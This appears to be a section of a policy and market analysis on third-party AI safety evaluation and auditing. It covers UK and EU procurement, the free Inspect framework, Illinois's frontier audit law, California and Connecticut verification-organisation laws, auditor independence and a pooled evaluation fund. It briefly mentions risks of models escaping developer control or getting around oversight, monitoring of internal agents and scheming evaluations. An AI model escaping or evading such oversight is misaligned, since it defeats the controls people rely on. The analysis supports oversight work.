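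Government procurement can be quick in Britain. Faculty started work eight weeks after the deadline for bids, and RAND Europe about two weeks after DSIT chose it. Both the RAND and Rethink Priorities contracts used lists of suppliers that the government had already approved, so a startup that hasn't joined the right list will wait longer. The EU was slower. It launched its tender in 2025 and FAR.AI announced its win only in February 2026, and developers can release and replace several frontier models in that time.

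Selling to governments doesn't guarantee that the public will see the results, either. The European Commission asked its contractors for new tests that only it may use. This keeps the tests out of developers' training data, but a startup can't show them to its next customer. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by the summer of 2026, and in August members of Congress started asking why. An evaluator that stopped selling to labs to escape their confidentiality agreements might find a government just as restrictive and have less chance of negotiating an exception.

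### Free software from a public body

A government institute can also take business from its own suppliers by giving away software they might sell. AISI wrote Inspect, a free framework for building and running tests of AI models. Inspect sends prompts to a model, manages long conversations, lets an agent use tools and grades the answers, which are many of the features an evaluation startup might otherwise build and charge for. AISI said from the start that the software was also for other evaluators, and Apollo Research adopted it in 2024.

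This helped Apollo, which sells its judgement about scheming and had little to gain from maintaining its own testing software, but it hurt anyone who hoped to sell Apollo that software. The same product can therefore help one safety startup and remove another's market. AISI benefits when more evaluators use Inspect, because its own staff can run more tests without rewriting them.

Vendors may still be able to charge governments for adapting free software. Inspect, which is free, already does part of what the EU's €1.08 million lot for agent-testing software covers, so the contractor could start from Inspect and bill for adapting it to the AI Office's needs. Promptfoo made money from its free software in much the same way, and Irregular sells testing while giving away SOLVE.

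Fresh attacks are harder to give away because they lose their value quickly. Dziemian and colleagues point out that labs learn little about a new model from old attacks, which is why Gray Swan keeps running contests with new scenarios. Gray Swan can therefore publish its software and still have new attacks to sell next quarter.

AISI also competes with vendors by testing labs' models for free. A lab has less reason to buy a hacking test if the British government already provides one. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept paying Irregular while working with government testers. They may want more tests than AISI has time to run, or a supplier that answers to them rather than to a minister.

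## Laws that require or license independent audits

A government can require labs to hire an outside auditor, which creates customers for AI safety vendors even if the government buys nothing itself. It can also decide who qualifies as an auditor and what else that auditor may sell to the same lab. Several American states passed laws on AI audits in 2026.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. On 6 July 2026 its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Each developer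 must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The Act covers catastrophic risks, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Most of the failures that AIUC insures are far too small to meet these thresholds.

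The auditor checks whether the lab has published a safety framework and followed it, made the required disclosures, and avoided misleading statements about risk. It doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. The lab writes the framework, so a lab with weak rules could pass by obeying them. But the lab has to explain in the framework how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The auditor must also assess the lab's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for safety have the power to act.

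The lab must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, though the lab can require that they be read on site and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's attorney general also gets only a redacted copy. These terms resemble the ones METR and Apollo negotiated, except that a lab can't let the arrangement lapse.

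A lab that skips its audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. For a lab with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. A lab that cared only about the fine would pay no more than $1 million for its first audit. Labs have other reasons to comply, including their reputations, and The Korea Times (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the law.

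Even so, the market will be small. If eight companies qualified and each paid $3 million a year, auditors would earn a total of $24 million a year. Some work may come before 2028, because *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that labs consider a trial audit before then. Startups will also have to compete with accounting firms. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm already knows the standards and could hire a startup's experts as subcontractors.

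### Independence when the lab pays

The Illinois law bars a lab from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The lab may pay for the audit as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the law as requiring "financially independent" auditors, but the law doesn't use that phrase.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares is surely one, so Anthropic probably couldn't hire Goodfire, in which it owns shares. A contract for other services is harder to classify, because it gives the auditor a reason to please the lab but the Act doesn't expressly forbid it. The Act also doesn't require individual auditors with a conflict of interest to step aside, though the audit report must disclose the conflict.

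The lab also chooses its auditor and can choose a different one next year. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to banks shopping among credit rating agencies before 2008.

### California and Connecticut

California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to write rules by 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors that have shown the agency they have expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer or deployer has to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

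An early draft of SB 813 would have given companies a much better reason to buy audits than the final law does. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the draft would have given the developer of a certified system a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care in an injury lawsuit, meaning the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

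BSA, a software industry group, argued that licensing IVOs was premature because California did not generally require private companies to get AI audits. This is a reasonable commercial point, since a licence is worth little to a startup if nobody needs a licensed auditor. A licence could still help an unknown vendor persuade a cautious deployer to buy.

A companion law, AB 1405, will allow only auditors on a state register to sell or conduct "covered" audits from 2029. SB 813 defines these as audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must turn down an audit if any financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This restriction is broader than the Illinois rule and could cover a large software contract.

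Connecticut's pilot programme, which became law in 2026, lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. An analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) says the law also requires an evaluation of the programme. Kalkar and colleagues report that the IVOs will check AI systems against state standards, and that companies that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

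Suppose a deployer has a 10% chance each year of facing a $5 million lawsuit, and verification would cut its chance of losing from 50% to 40%. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $50,000 a year. A startup could build a business on that if it had hundreds of customers and could verify each system cheaply. But nobody knows yet how much weight Connecticut's courts will give to verification as evidence.

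### Proposals in Congress

Two federal proposals from the summer of 2026 would create more work for auditors than Illinois law does. Kalkar and colleagues describe a discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, under which IVOs licensed by CAISI would audit frontier models twice a year. The draft would override some state laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection would make it easier for small firms to enter the market but give auditors less reason to be careful. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce.

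Neither proposal had become law by October 2026. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Kalkar and colleagues say the bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. A report of a serious but less urgent problem would have little legal force.

A startup preparing for the Illinois audits has some protection against a weak federal law. Illinois will let a lab follow federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules include substantially equivalent independent audits. But Congress could still override the Illinois law, and the June draft would override some state AI laws.

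### Selling a lab both tools and audits

Kalkar and colleagues argue that an IVO shouldn't sell advice or repairs to a company it evaluates. They base this on a rule from financial auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, because those services can be more lucrative than the audit and an auditor might go easy on a client to keep them. The rule would also stop auditors from having to judge their own work.

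The laws don't say whether software counts, but it probably should. If a lab uses a startup's monitor to watch its internal agents, an auditor has to assess that monitor as one of the lab's controls, so a startup that both supplied the monitor and audited the lab would be auditing its own product.

Suppose a startup charges each of four labs $1 million a year for a monitor and $500,000 for an evaluation, so its revenue is $6 million. Under a strict separation rule, it could sell each lab only one of the two services.

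| What the startup sells | Annual revenue |
|---|---|
| Monitors to all four labs | $4 million |
| Monitors to two labs, evaluations to the other two | $3 million |
| Evaluations to all four labs | $2 million |
| Evaluations to all four labs, monitors to 100 deployers at $40,000 each | $6 million |

If labs were the startup's only possible customers, it would earn the most by giving up evaluation. A separation rule could therefore make audits more trustworthy but leave fewer firms willing to do them, unless compulsory audits raised the price of an audit above what labs pay for tools. But the rule applies only to companies that the startup audits, so the startup could audit labs and still keep its full revenue by selling the monitor to deployers.

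Apollo comes close to this last arrangement, since it evaluates labs and offers Watcher to companies that use coding agents. Irregular would have a harder choice, because it both tests labs' models and helps train those models to be safer. Goodfire is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training, so this rule would prevent it from auditing OpenAI.

The difference between an audit and advice isn't always obvious. Illinois, for example, expects auditors to recommend improvements when they find that a lab has broken the rules. A workable rule would let the auditor explain what should change but require the lab to make the change itself or hire someone else to do it. Trial audits need a similar limit, because a startup that repairs a lab's procedures in 2027 would be auditing its own repairs in 2028.

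The Illinois Act doesn't expressly bar auditors from selling other products or services to the labs they audit, so a lab could reward a lenient audit with a bigger software contract six months later. The Act's ban on making "any payment" depend on the audit's results might cover that contract, but the state would struggle to prove the connection.

### Cooling-off periods and working conditions

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contract terms prevent labs from shopping for a favourable auditor. It recommends a waiting period for people who move between a lab and an auditor, in either direction.

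Early drafts of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it, so they can apply for one as soon as the audit ends. A year's wait would discourage this, but it would also shrink an already small pool of auditors, many of whom come from labs or hope to work at one.

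Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation. Staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo, Transluce and AIUC helped write the paper. Their organisations could gain from wider demand for audits, although the proposed nonprofit would also make their work harder.

An auditor with no financial conflict can still do a poor job if it has too little time or access. AEF-1, a standard that Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for a credible evaluation. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) explain that evaluators need open-ended query access to a model and, ideally, access to its internals. They also need enough time and computing power to follow up on their findings, and control over their methods and how they present the results. They should be open about their methods.

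The Illinois law meets only some of these conditions. The audit report has to describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, and the auditor has a strong right to documents. But the Act sets no minimum time or computing budget, and it doesn't clearly entitle the auditor to run its own tests on a model. The compulsory audit might therefore be mostly document review, even for a startup whose main skill is attacking models.

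Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 also does not address whether an evaluator can keep its access over time. They studied 12 evaluation projects in Africa and found that teams that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing power or models never had more than partial independence. METR has far more resources, but it also relies on labs for access to unreleased models.

### A fund that assigns the evaluators

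Even with these safeguards, the lab still picks its auditor. Kalkar and colleagues propose taking that choice away. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex assessments. A fund administrator would select, assign and pay the IVOs, while a separate body decided which organisations qualified. Neither the companies nor the IVOs could help govern the fund. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and give grants for new methods and new evaluators.

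Drug companies already pay fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Kalkar and colleagues also cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which collects compulsory fees from public companies. This precedent is weaker because the board oversees auditors, but the companies still hire them. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the state's cost of running its audit law. This will give the state a way to collect money from developers, but the money won't pay for the audits.

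The fund would remove the most obvious pressure on a startup to please a lab. An evaluator that wrote a harsh report on OpenAI could still get its next assignment, perhaps at Google. But it would depend on the fund's administrator, who might be the only large buyer of its work. In discussing sales to labs, Tom McGrath of Goodfire worried about a market with one buyer, and a fund could create such a market by law. A startup with an unusual method would have to persuade a single committee to pay for it.

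### Where to send scarce evaluators

The administrator would also have to decide whether to concentrate on labs or deployers. Kalkar and colleagues think lawmakers are focusing IVOs too narrowly on labs and catastrophic risks. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need to know how a system works in their own setting. For example, the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent check.

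Deployers often lack the information evaluators need. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system and failed to give the state's auditors complete data on time. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require developers to share information with IVOs that evaluate their customers' systems. A startup that sells to deployers could then learn how a lab built and tested a model without having the lab as a customer.

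The case for starting with labs is that few people can do the hardest work, and a flaw in one widely used model affects everyone who builds on it. Suppose 200 people can inspect a training run, and a thorough audit of one lab takes ten of them a year. Eight labs would need 80 people. If the other 120 each worked 220 days a year and split their time equally among 10,000 deployers, each deployer would get less than three days. Those 120 people could probably prevent more harm by examining the eight labs more closely.

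Brundage and colleagues take a similar approach to the depth of audits. They recommend audits that roughly match the best current practice for all frontier developers, and soon, stricter audits for the most advanced ones, in which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level they describe, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the lab, but they say nobody can do this yet. Developing that ability will probably require some of the same people who can inspect a training run.

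But checking a hiring tool mostly takes different people than auditing a training run. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include experts in the setting where a system operates, such as disability specialists for an accessibility test. Few of those experts could audit a training run, so sending them to deployers would take little away from the labs. Labs and deployers compete mainly for a small group of technical specialists, and there is a strong argument for sending those specialists to the labs first.
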